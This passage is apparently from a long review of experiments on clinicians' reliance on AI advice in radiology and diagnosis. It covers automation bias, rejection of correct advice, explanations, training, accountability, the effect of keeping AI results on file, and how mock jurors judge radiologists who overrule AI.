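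The measure of error may have hidden even more. The paper gives an average error of 0.05 BI-RADS categories for radiologists with low experience of AI and 0.06 for those with high experience. More than a third of all ratings were wrong by at least one category, so averages this small are possible only if ratings that were too high cancelled out those that were too low. The wrong suggestions were also balanced between too high and too low, so a reader who copied all 30 would have had an average error of zero. If the researchers compared the video groups on this measure, they could not have detected over-reliance.

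The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists whichever video they watched, but weak evidence that attitude makes no difference.

### The same advice with an AI or a human label

Studies can also test attitude by changing what people believe about the source of the advice, while leaving their existing views alone. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) did this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant saw eight chest X-ray cases with written advice, which was right for six cases and wrong for two.

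Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both sources were described as having performed on par with experts in the field.

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from AI. But the label had no significant effect on how often they reached the right diagnosis, whether the advice was right or wrong. It also didn't significantly change the ratings given by the other physicians, who had less experience with X-rays.

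Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect the radiologists' actual opinions. Either way, what radiologists say about AI advice can be a poor predictor of whether they will follow it.

The researchers also measured attitude toward AI with a questionnaire, but it did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. This result is not very informative, because each radiologist received only two pieces of wrong advice, too few to tell susceptible radiologists from unlucky ones. No questionnaire could have predicted the difference well. About 28% of the radiologists accepted both pieces and about 28% rejected both, close to the 25% and 25% expected if every radiologist had the same even chance of accepting each piece.

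The comparison of labels uses group averages and random assignment, so it does not have this weakness. It is therefore the better evidence that disliking AI in itself gives radiologists little protection from its errors.

### General attitude and trust in one system

Surveys often measure physicians' opinions of medical AI in general, which are different from their trust in the particular system they use. Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, surveyed 498 German physicians, most of them radiologists, and found that enthusiasm and scepticism formed two separate scales. A physician can therefore score high on both, which is the mixed attitude found in the video experiment. Physicians who knew AI well or used it at work were more enthusiastic.

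The survey did not record diagnoses, so it cannot show whether enthusiasts follow more wrong advice. A survey of burnout among radiologists has the same limitation, because it also measured a general attitude, acceptance of AI.

Some evidence suggests that trust in a particular system matters more than general trust in such systems. In *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) asked 26 British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) to choose prescriptions for 20 simulated patients. They answered, saw computer advice that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer. GPs' trust in this system, their confidence in their decision and the difficulty of the task influenced how often they switched. Their general trust in such systems was not significantly associated with switching.

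However, a GP can switch from a wrong answer to a right one, so switching does not necessarily show over-reliance. Only 5.2% of the 520 answers, or about 27, were correct ones that GPs changed after wrong advice, which Goddard considered too few to analyse easily. The result supports a link between trust in a specific system and following its advice, but not following its wrong advice in particular.

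A later experiment from Seoul varied the accuracy of the AI itself. According to RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection*, 20 thoracic radiologists and 10 residents read 120 chest X-rays, half of them from people with lung cancer, first without AI and later with it. In the second session, some used a high-accuracy AI and the others used a low-accuracy one, and none of them knew there were two.

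With the better AI, readers' sensitivity for individual tumours rose from 53% to 63% and their specificity from 88% to 94%. Readers with the worse AI improved on neither measure. Readers also changed their answers more often with the better AI. Chang Min Park, who led the study, attributes this to trust and argues that people are more susceptible to an AI that performs well.

That explanation is plausible, since readers could see how often the AI agreed with their own findings. But readers with no particular trust in either system could have behaved the same way, because a better AI makes more suggestions that still look right when the reader rechecks the image. The frequency of changes also includes both corrected errors and new ones.

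To isolate the effect of trust earned through accuracy, an experimenter would have to show two groups the same wrong suggestion after giving one a run of accurate advice and the other a run of inaccurate advice. The Cologne experiment did not vary the accuracy of the early advice, and the Seoul experiment gave its groups different advice on the same images. The idea that an AI's reliability makes its rare errors more dangerous is reasonable, but in radiology only indirect evidence supports it, such as the 2004 CAD experiment.

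### Explanations and quick agreement

Developers often add explanations to AI results so that users can judge when to trust the results. In an experiment described in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that they could accept, modify or reject. The advice came with either a "local" explanation, which was a box around the suspicious area, or a "global" one, which was a set of similar images from earlier patients.

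| | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Local explanation | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global explanation | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The researchers measured "simple trust" by how quickly a physician agreed or disagreed with the advice. With local explanations, physicians decided faster and were more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

This resembles the predicted effect of a favourable attitude, which is to follow both right and wrong advice more often. But compared with global explanations, local ones raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by only 2.5 when it was wrong. On these figures, local explanations would give better results overall unless the AI was wrong more than 75% of the time. The 2.5-point drop is also small enough that it could be due to chance. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors,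 warns about relying too much on AI, and physicians did badly with wrong advice under both formats, but the case against boxes in particular is weak.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help. In the medical part of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 83.8% with an AI that explained its output and 79.1% with one that did not. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the improvement must have come from fewer false positives. The video experiment found no such benefit from its heatmaps and charts. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, explanations did not make doctors significantly more likely to follow a suggestion.

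Explanations can also lower trust without changing what people do. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) asked 20 Dutch radiologists and residents to assess seven CT scans, first alone and then with a real AI that located lung nodules and predicted whether each was malignant. For half of the readers, the screen also listed each nodule's characteristics, such as its size and margin. Trust, measured by questionnaire, fell during the session in this group but did not change significantly in the other. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they revised their assessments.

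The loss of trust was reasonable, because some radiologists noticed that the AI gave different predictions for nodules with the same listed characteristics. Two radiologists had written those lists by hand, so the lists could not explain how the AI had reached its predictions. With ten readers in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in behaviour. Still, its result agrees with Gaube and colleagues' finding that people's stated opinions of an AI can change or differ while they rely on its advice about as much.

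### When clinicians reject right advice

AI suggestions are right more often than wrong in most experiments, and in practice with any useful product, so even a modest tendency to reject right advice can cause many errors. In the video experiment, a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been correct on 22 of 30 ratings (73%), while the radiologists were correct on 64%. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time.

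Based on the routes in the table, radiologists followed a wrong suggestion in roughly 15% of all ratings and moved away from a right one in roughly 13%. A wrong suggestion was far more likely to lead to an error than a right one, but there were nearly three times as many right suggestions, so under-reliance caused almost as many errors as over-reliance.

Much of this under-reliance was excess caution. Of the ratings that were higher than the AI's correct suggestion, 87% were for breasts whose true category was 2, a benign finding. Raising such a breast to category 3 or 4 would lead to an unnecessary repeat examination or biopsy.

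When radiologists rated a breast lower than the AI had correctly suggested, the breast was usually in category 4 or 5. Radiologists who read at least five mammograms a week made 95% of these low ratings. Some would have had little consequence, since a woman moved from category 5 to 4 still has a biopsy, but moving a cancer from 4 to 3 could delay its diagnosis by months.

However, rejecting a "right" suggestion was not always a medical mistake. The researchers took the true category from the original clinical reports and one further expert reading, not from biopsies, so a participant may sometimes have defensibly disagreed with colleagues. Participants also used their own monitors, which can hide fine detail. Even radiologists with no bias against AI would disagree under these conditions.

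The GPs in Goddard's study showed a similar pattern. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it, although the advice was right 70% of the time. They corrected about 68 of the roughly 180 wrong answers that were followed by right advice (38%), and abandoned about 27 of the roughly 79 right answers that were followed by wrong advice (34%). These estimates assume that their first answers were equally accurate whether the advice that followed was right or wrong.

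On this estimate, correct advice was hardly more persuasive than incorrect advice. The GPs relied too little on the system when it could have helped them and too much when it misled them. Raising or lowering their overall trust in it would have reduced one problem and worsened the other.

Under-reliance also appears with language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases using conventional resources, with or without a language model. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have gained so little from the model because they distrusted it, but they also had to write their own questions to it, and some may have written poor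 ones.

Distrust of algorithms is common in other fields too. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found algorithm aversion and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. A count of studies does not show how large the effect is, and Gaube's radiologists showed aversion only in their ratings. A radiologist who does not dislike AI may still reject correct advice out of confidence in their own reading, and the video experiment cannot distinguish this from aversion.

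### Training in AI as a protection

Knowing how AI fails might offer radiologists more protection than their general attitudes toward it. Ewals and colleagues gave readers a tutorial on their AI system's abilities and common mistakes, using three example scans. Readers' average score on an 11-question test of how the system behaves rose from 5.7 to 8.6, but their trust in it did not change significantly. The study compared two versions of the tutorial, one of which added a quiz with feedback, but had no group without a tutorial. It therefore shows that readers learned about the AI, but not whether this made them better at using it.

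*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint by Qazi and colleagues, reports a stronger test of whether trained physicians resist wrong advice. The study recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

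Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the answers on diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the inserted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

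That average covers all six cases, but only three had errors. If the errors did not lower performance on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result does not depend much on how good ChatGPT-4o was, although a newer model would make such errors less often.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm, and its cases were text rather than images. Training may also help physicians who fail to use correct advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, from 2026, cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they also receive training in AI. Training that makes physicians more willing to use a model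 could improve their results when it is right but leave them vulnerable to its errors.

Warnings about individual answers look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors inserted in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

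The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped, because it gave physicians a reason to doubt some recommendations and accept others, which a general message about AI cannot do. The light was based on ratings from three language models from different families, which could probably detect many of the inserted errors. They might do worse with the errors that a real system makes, because models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes, and the light would then be green for a wrong recommendation.

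## Responsibility for the decision and AI results kept on file

Making clinicians feel responsible for the diagnosis, or holding them accountable for it afterwards, is a more general proposal than warning them about individual answers. Dratsch suggested this after the Cologne experiment, and some experiments in simulated cockpits support it. But one form of accountability seemed to backfire in an experiment with radiologists, who followed wrong AI results slightly more often when they believed the results would stay in the patient's file.

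### Why sharing a task can weaken the sense of duty

Kupfer and colleagues describe diffusion of responsibility as unconsciously handing one's own duty to co-workers, and they cite research in which this also occurred when the co-worker was a machine. On this account, a radiologist who half-consciously counts on the AI to find the tumour puts less thought into the image and uses the AI's result as a shortcut. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings similarly argues that decision aids in military software can erode accountability by acting as a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their decisions.

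Social loafing means working less hard on a task in a team than alone. According to research reviewed in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), loafing is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner performs well, and when both partners do the same work. A good AI tool meets the last two conditions because it analyzes the same image as the radiologist and is usually right. But the radiologist signs the report, so everyone knows whose diagnosis it is, which should limit loafing.

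Feeling less responsible can be reasonable. If software finds tumours much better than its user does, the user contributes little and may do harm by intervening too often. Diffusion of responsibility is a problem only if people check less than the software's error rate warrants.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in a simulated cockpit, where 80 students watched gauges and a map while keeping a symbol on a moving target. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the aid was fallible and the gauges were not.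 They still gave more correct responses overall, 89 against 84.

Afterwards, the students with the aid rated how far it had let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks. Those who gave higher ratings had made more errors of both kinds. Diffusion of responsibility predicts this, but the students who made more errors were also more likely to believe that the aid improved their accuracy, so trust may explain the errors just as well. Because the students gave these ratings after the tasks, some may only have been describing how much they had relied on the aid.

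### Experiments that made people answerable

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied accountability directly in a flight simulation study published in 2000. Kupfer and colleagues report that participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants verified the system's recommendations more often and made better decisions.

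*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* provides similar evidence. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. This is consistent with accountable students checking the aid instead of complying with it.

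Results with professional pilots were less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made pilots of highly automated aircraft accountable in simulated flights, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did better, but the researchers found this in an analysis they ran after the fact. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case telling other pilots they are accountable would not make them check more.

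In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people, most of them psychology students, played the part of personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that showed the AI's suitability score for each one. The researchers built three errors into each task. Two applicants who lacked an essential qualification scored too high, and one qualified applicant scored too low. Participants could discover the errors only by opening pages with more detail.

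One group read that European data-protection law required them to verify the AI's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A second group read that similar systems had made errors. A control group read neither message.

| | Control | Told they were responsible | Warned of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages of finer detail opened, first job | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
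| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |

Only the group warned of errors opened significantly more pages than the control group, and neither message led to significantly better choices. The choices are weak evidence because every group already picked more than four of the five right applicants on average. The lack of extra checking by the group that got the other message is more informative, although the experiment had about 30 people per group and could have missed a small effect.

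The message about responsibility may also have been too weak. The group that read it reported feeling more responsible, 3.5 on a five-point scale against 2.6 in the control group. But participants were rating whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data-protection law, and only this group's instructions had mentioned the law. Kupfer and colleagues suggest another reason, which Skitka and her co-authors had noticed earlier. People in an experiment expect the researchers to judge them, so even a control group feels somewhat accountable.

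Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which holding people accountable for how they decided improved their decisions, but holding them accountable for the outcome did not. Participants in the hiring experiment read a message that combined the two: they were responsible for the selection and would be asked about their reasoning.

Neither the 2000 flight simulation nor the hiring experiment tested clinicians. A student may never have thought about who is accountable for a simulated decision, but a radiologist signs reports every day under a professional duty to patients, so a reminder of that duty may add little.

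Explaining the errors people make with automation may do more than reminding them to check. In a second experiment in her NASA report, Skitka gave 144 students different instructions for the cockpit task. She told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must, and she taught a third group about the typical errors people make with such aids and how to prevent them. The third group followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.3 in the group told that they must verify and 3.8 in the group told that they could. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference. But the explanation didn't help students notice events that the aid had failed to announce, which are closer to the cancers that radiologists overlook when the AI marks nothing.

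### Inspecting after a partner or a robot

In the same experiment, students working in pairs made no fewer errors than students working alone. The second student in each pair also had to solve a sheet of multiplication problems, so this was a weak test of whether a colleague helps. Inspection tasks are closer to reading an X-ray that software has already marked.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others saw marks from a robot that they believed had inspected the boards first. The researchers had staged the inspection so that the robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the images but missed five in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five defects, and students working alone found 4.2.

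Participants had to move a small window over the board with the mouse to see each part clearly, so the researchers knew where they had looked. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface and reported high effort. Cymek and colleagues infer that the students who worked after the robot searched just as widely but paid less attention to what they saw. If that is right, readers in the Nottingham study may also have looked at cancers without registering them.

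Shared responsibility is only one possible reason for the difference. The robot's marks drew attention to certain places, and the students working alone had no marks. The students working alone had also been finding defects throughout the task, while the students working with the robot had gone through 240 images without finding any defect that it had missed. People often overlook things they rarely find. To isolate the effect of responsibility, a study would need to show both groups the same marks, with only one group believing that the final decision was theirs alone.

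In Cymek's 2024 experiments, people searched for rare targets in a task designed to resemble mammography, working alone or in pairs in which one person inspected each image after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, pairs showed no sign of loafing. When the marks were visible, second inspectors searched for significantly less time than first inspectors but found just as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone.

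Less searching did cause misses in an earlier experiment that Cymek reviews, in which people proofread documents after someone else. They spent less time and missed more errors only if the first person had been highly reliable. This resembles the older CAD results, in which experience with a good tool may have made readers less watchful when it failed. There is also some evidence from a study of double reading in mammography, where hiding the first radiologist's result from the second led to marginally more detected cancers and slightly more false alarms.

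These results suggest that the order of work matters more than knowing that someone else is checking. In a simulated chemical plant, people who inspected first did not reduce their effort, although they knew a second check would follow. A radiologist who interprets an image before switching on the AI is in the position of the first inspector, while one who uses the AI as a concurrent reader is in the position of the second.

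Clinicians who use AI seem clear about who is responsible. For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 professionals in cancer care and one developer of medical AI. Several firmly held that a clinician who accepts a wrong AI result is responsible for the error. One said it is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI". But a few described colleagues who accepted the AI's decision over their own assessment, or found it easier to click and move on than to verify.

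Clinicians can therefore know that they are responsible and still check too little. The interviews cannot show how often this happens, because they contain no diagnoses and because people judge their colleagues' habits more readily than their own. They do make it less likely that over-reliance comes from a mistaken belief that the AI is in charge. If diffusion of responsibility plays a part, it probably affects clinicians' moment-to-moment attention rather than their beliefs about their duties.

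### The keep-or-delete experiment

The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* describes a 2023 experiment led by Michael Bernstein that tested a concrete form of accountability, a permanent record of the AI's conclusions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays came from people with lung cancer. For each X-ray, they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

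The radiologists read the images without AI in the first session. In the other three, each image carried the label "Normal" or "Abnormal". The radiologists believed they were evaluating a different AI program each time, but the researchers had written the labels and used the same ones in all three sessions. The labels were right for 78 images and wrong for 12, with four cancers labeled "Normal" and eight healthy images labeled "Abnormal".

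In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would not be saved. In another, they said the results would be kept, and to reinforce this, an experimenter on a video call read each result aloud. In the last session, the results were also kept, and a box marked the suspicious region whenever the label was "Abnormal". The researchers left one radiologist out of the analysis, so the figures below describe the other five.

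| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said normal (4 images) | False positives when the AI said abnormal (8 images) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong labels did considerable harm in every session. The radiologists found the four cancers almost every time when they read unaided, so nearly all the later misses reversed a correct reading. The healthy images were much harder. Even without AI, the radiologists wanted a CT scan for about half of them, though this figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 19% to 82%).

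The session without AI always came first, which was also a weakness of the Nottingham study. But a general shift in how readily the radiologists ordered scans cannot explain these results, because misses and false positives both rose where the AI was wrong, while accuracy improved where it was right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong AI results cause both kinds of error. Bernstein and two colleagues, whose experiment included unaided readings, later criticised the Cologne experiment for having none.

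Keeping the AI results on file had a much smaller effect. False positives were 5.5 percentage points more common when the results were kept than when they were deleted (p = 0.03). Missed cancers were also 6.3 points more common, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

### Why a record might push readers toward agreement

The researchers predicted that radiologists would catch fewer of the AI's errors when they thought the results would stay on file, because disagreeing with the AI would feel risky. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told The Brown Daily Herald that a radiologist may have been right to disagree with the AI a hundred times, but the one time they were wrong is "now in the patient's file" and can be used against them. If accountability makes people check more carefully, however, radiologists should have caught more errors when they thought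 the results would be kept.

An invented example shows how a recorded AI result could change a radiologist's decision without changing what she sees. Suppose she gives a shadow a 2% chance of being cancer and regards a missed cancer as 40 times as bad for herself as an unnecessary scan. Sending the patient home then carries an expected harm to her of 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 unnecessary scans. That is less than the harm of one scan, so she doesn't order it. If the AI's "abnormal" is on file, a lawyer could point to a warning that she overruled. If this makes the same miss 60 times as bad for her, the expected harm rises to 1.2 and she orders the scan.

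A recorded "normal" could have the reverse effect, since a radiologist who misses a cancer could point out that the AI missed it too. If this lowered the figure from 40 to 30, she would send home a patient with a 3% chance of cancer whom she would otherwise have scanned. A record could therefore increase both false positives and missed cancers if radiologists feel that disagreeing with the AI is riskier than sharing its mistake. Experiments with mock jurors have tested whether jurors judge radiologists this way.

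The legal explanation fits the false positives better than the missed cancers. The readers were already divided over the eight healthy images, so a slight fear of overruling the AI could change a decision. They had recognised the four cancers with little trouble, and a radiologist seems less likely to drop a strong suspicion of cancer to avoid a recorded disagreement with the AI.

This result may be compatible with the 2000 flight simulation, because participants there had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, which they could best do by checking the automation. By contrast, a file containing both the AI's result and the radiologist's report shows whether the two agree, and a radiologist can make the two agree without examining the image more carefully. The file also shows how a case turned out but not how carefully the radiologist reached the decision, and the sources cited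 by Kupfer and colleagues suggest that answering for outcomes alone does not improve decisions.

The radiologists in Bernstein's experiment also believed they had to answer for their accuracy in every session. To encourage effort, the researchers had told them that a senior colleague would compare their performance with that of the other readers. Wrong AI results still misled them. Because every session included this pressure, the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

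Explanations unrelated to the law are also possible. Hearing that the software's results would be deleted may have made the software seem less important or less finished, so the radiologists gave it less weight. The researchers did not vary the fear of lawsuits separately from whether the results were kept. An experiment could separate the two by keeping the AI's results in a research database that nobody could link to the patient. If deference to the AI stayed high, fear of lawsuits would not be the reason.

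### A difference of about two readings

Five radiologists reading eight healthy images make 40 readings per session. A difference of 5.5 percentage points is therefore about two readings. For the missed cancers there were only 20 readings per session, so 6.3 points is about one. (The published percentages come from a statistical model, so the actual counts may differ slightly.)

A p-value of 0.03 is surprisingly low for a difference of two readings. If exactly two readings had changed, both toward agreement with the AI, a simple sign test would give p = 0.5. The published value depends on the model's assumptions about how readings by the same person vary, and five readers are too few to check those assumptions. The researchers also compared the session with kept results and no box with each of the other two AI sessions, on both kinds of error. Two of the four comparisons had p-values just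 below 0.05, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for four tests. However, all four differences were in the direction the researchers had predicted.

The six readers also seem to have been co-authors, since their initials match those of radiologists whom the Brown Daily Herald lists as co-authors. This is less of a problem because the researchers hid the purpose of the experiment from them until the end. Still, all six worked at the same institution as the researchers, and colleagues may guess more than strangers would. The radiologist whom the researchers left out had partly seen through the cover story and suspected that the experiment was about his or her behaviour.

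That radiologist also reported not noticing whether the AI's results would be kept or deleted. Leaving such a reader out is reasonable when studying how people respond to a record they know about. For a hospital, though, it matters that one reader in six missed the difference even though an experimenter was reading the results aloud. Radiologists in a busy reading room may seldom think about what the file will contain.

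Session order is a smaller problem for this comparison than for the others, because the researchers randomised which of the two sessions without a box came first. Still, five readers cannot be split evenly between two orders, and the radiologists may have become warier of the AI or more used to it from one session to the next.

None of the radiologists could really be sued. The researchers argue that this and other artificial features of the experiment probably made the effect smaller than it would be in practice. That is possible, but real consequences could also make radiologists examine the image more carefully before they sign, which would reduce the errors. We cannot tell from the experiment which prediction is right.

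A convincing replication would have to be far larger. To reliably detect a difference between 80.5% and 86%, an experiment would need about 700 readings per condition if all readings were independent. Fewer would be enough if the same radiologists read the same images in both conditions, but 40 is still very few. The experiment should also use radiologists with no connection to the researchers and balance the order of the conditions.

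Keeping AI results on file might not harm patients on balance, even if the effect were confirmed. By this experiment's labels, the AI was right on 78 images and wrong on 12. If keeping a record made radiologists five percentage points more likely to agree with the AI on every image, they would make about four more correct decisions and 0.6 more errors. The gain would be smaller if they already accepted nearly all the correct results, but it could easily exceed the loss.

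A hospital that deletes AI results loses evidence of when its software fails, and the regular local tests that Clauser recommends would recover only part of it. Hospitals could instead keep the results and ask radiologists to note briefly why they disagreed. Radiologists would then have to answer for their reasoning, which is the kind of accountability that seems to help, and their defence would be on file beside the disagreement. But if only disagreement required a note, agreeing would be less work, and the requirement could strengthen the tendency to defer to the AI, which it was meant to weaken.

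### The box around the suspicious region

Bernstein's team also presents the box as a remedy. When the AI results were kept on file, radiologists missed the four mislabelled cancers 20.7% of the time in the session with boxes and 33.0% of the time in the session without them (p = 0.04). With boxes, false positives fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, but not significantly (p = 0.19), and radiologists found more of the cancers that the AI had correctly labelled "Abnormal" (p < 0.001).

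The benefit on correctly labelled cancers is easy to understand, since a box shows the reader where to look. The fall in misses among the four mislabelled cancers is odd. They were labelled "Normal", and a box appeared only when the label was "Abnormal", so the radiologists saw them without a box in both sessions. Anything that helped must have come from the rest of the session.

The researchers suggest that boxes saved readers effort on the abnormal cases and left them more attention for the others. Boxes may also have exposed the AI's mistakes. A reader who sees healthy lung inside a box has a clear reason to distrust the next result, whereas the word "Abnormal" alone is harder to refute.

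The order of the sessions could explain the difference more simply. The session with boxes was always last, so the radiologists were reading the same 90 images for the fourth time. By then they had more practice with the task and had seen more AI results that looked wrong. The difference is also only two or three readings out of 20.

Boxes did not protect physicians from wrong advice in the RSNA-reported experiment with 220 participants. It compared boxes with another kind of explanation, while Bernstein's experiment compared them with no boxes, so the two results do not contradict each other. A box is a sensible way to show where the AI has found something, but it gives the radiologist nothing to check when the AI has overlooked a cancer.

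## How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

Bernstein's team expected radiologists to defer to AI results that stay on file, because a lawyer could later use a disagreement against them. Whether that fear is realistic depends partly on jurors, who often decide whether a doctor was negligent in the United States. In two experiments, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues asked about 1,600 members of the public to judge invented lawsuits. Participants blamed a radiologist more for missing something an AI had found. But the results give radiologists a stronger reason to order unnecessary tests than to overlook a cancer.

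### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

The first experiment appeared in NEJM AI in 2025. In it, 652 US adults read about a stroke patient whose radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain. Another 682 read about a patient who died after a radiologist missed a lung cancer and treatment came late. Each person answered a single question, reproduced in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025): did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient? The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

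Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the story. The radiologist made the same error in all five, and only the part about AI changed. The shares below come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
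|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its "abnormal" results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist overruled an AI that was right, the share of mock jurors siding with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher in the brain case (p = 0.01) and 13.5 points higher in the cancer case (p = 0.04) than in the version without AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was 6.3 points lower in the brain case and 1.7 points lower in the cancer case, but neither difference was statistically significant. With about 130 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect.

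Bernstein told Brown University, in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, that people often think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Jurors could blame a radiologist who ignored a correct warning without believing this, because any warning gives a careful person a reason to look again. To find out whether the penalty is specific to AI, the researchers would have needed a version in which a human colleague had spotted the bleed.

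Hindsight probably makes jurors blame the radiologist more. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied radiology lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois. He observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. An AI result on file also shows them that the abnormality was pointed out at the time.

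The participants read much less detail than a real jury would hear, and the percentages describe individual opinions instead of verdicts. A moderate gap in individual opinions can become a large gap in verdicts. If 12 people drawn at random from one of these groups voted without discussion and a simple majority decided, the patient would win about 56% of the brain cases without AI and about 92% of those in which the AI had found the bleed. This calculation only illustrates how the gap could grow, because real juries deliberate and many need more than a simple majority. Expert witnesses could narrow the gap by explaining why the radiologist's reading was reasonable.

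### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

The false omission rate in the table is the share of an AI's "normal" results that are wrong, and the false discovery rate is the share of its "abnormal" results that are wrong. In the brain case, mentioning the relevant rate cut the share of participants who sided with the patient by 16 percentage points when the AI had missed the bleed and by 24 when it had found it. In the cancer case, the reductions were only 7 and 6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have judged the two cases differently because of the diseases or the severity of the outcomes.

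Bernstein's explanation is that people sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts an AI once they know the AI is imperfect. That fits the 50% rate well, since overruling an alarm is easier to defend if half of all alarms are false. It fits the 1% rate less well, because an AI whose "normal" results are right 99% of the time sounds very reliable. Participants may instead have concluded that a bleed missed by such an accurate system must have been unusually hard to see.

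A single AI could have both rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 brain scans show a bleed, and the software is right on 90% of the scans with a bleed and 90% of those without. It flags 90 scans with a bleed and 90 without, so half of its alarms are false. It clears 810 scans without a bleed and 10 with one, so about 1.2% of its "normal" results are wrong. The experiment tested only the figures that help the defence. In a real trial, the defence could say that half the alarms are false, and the patient's lawyer could reply that the software catches 90% of bleeds.

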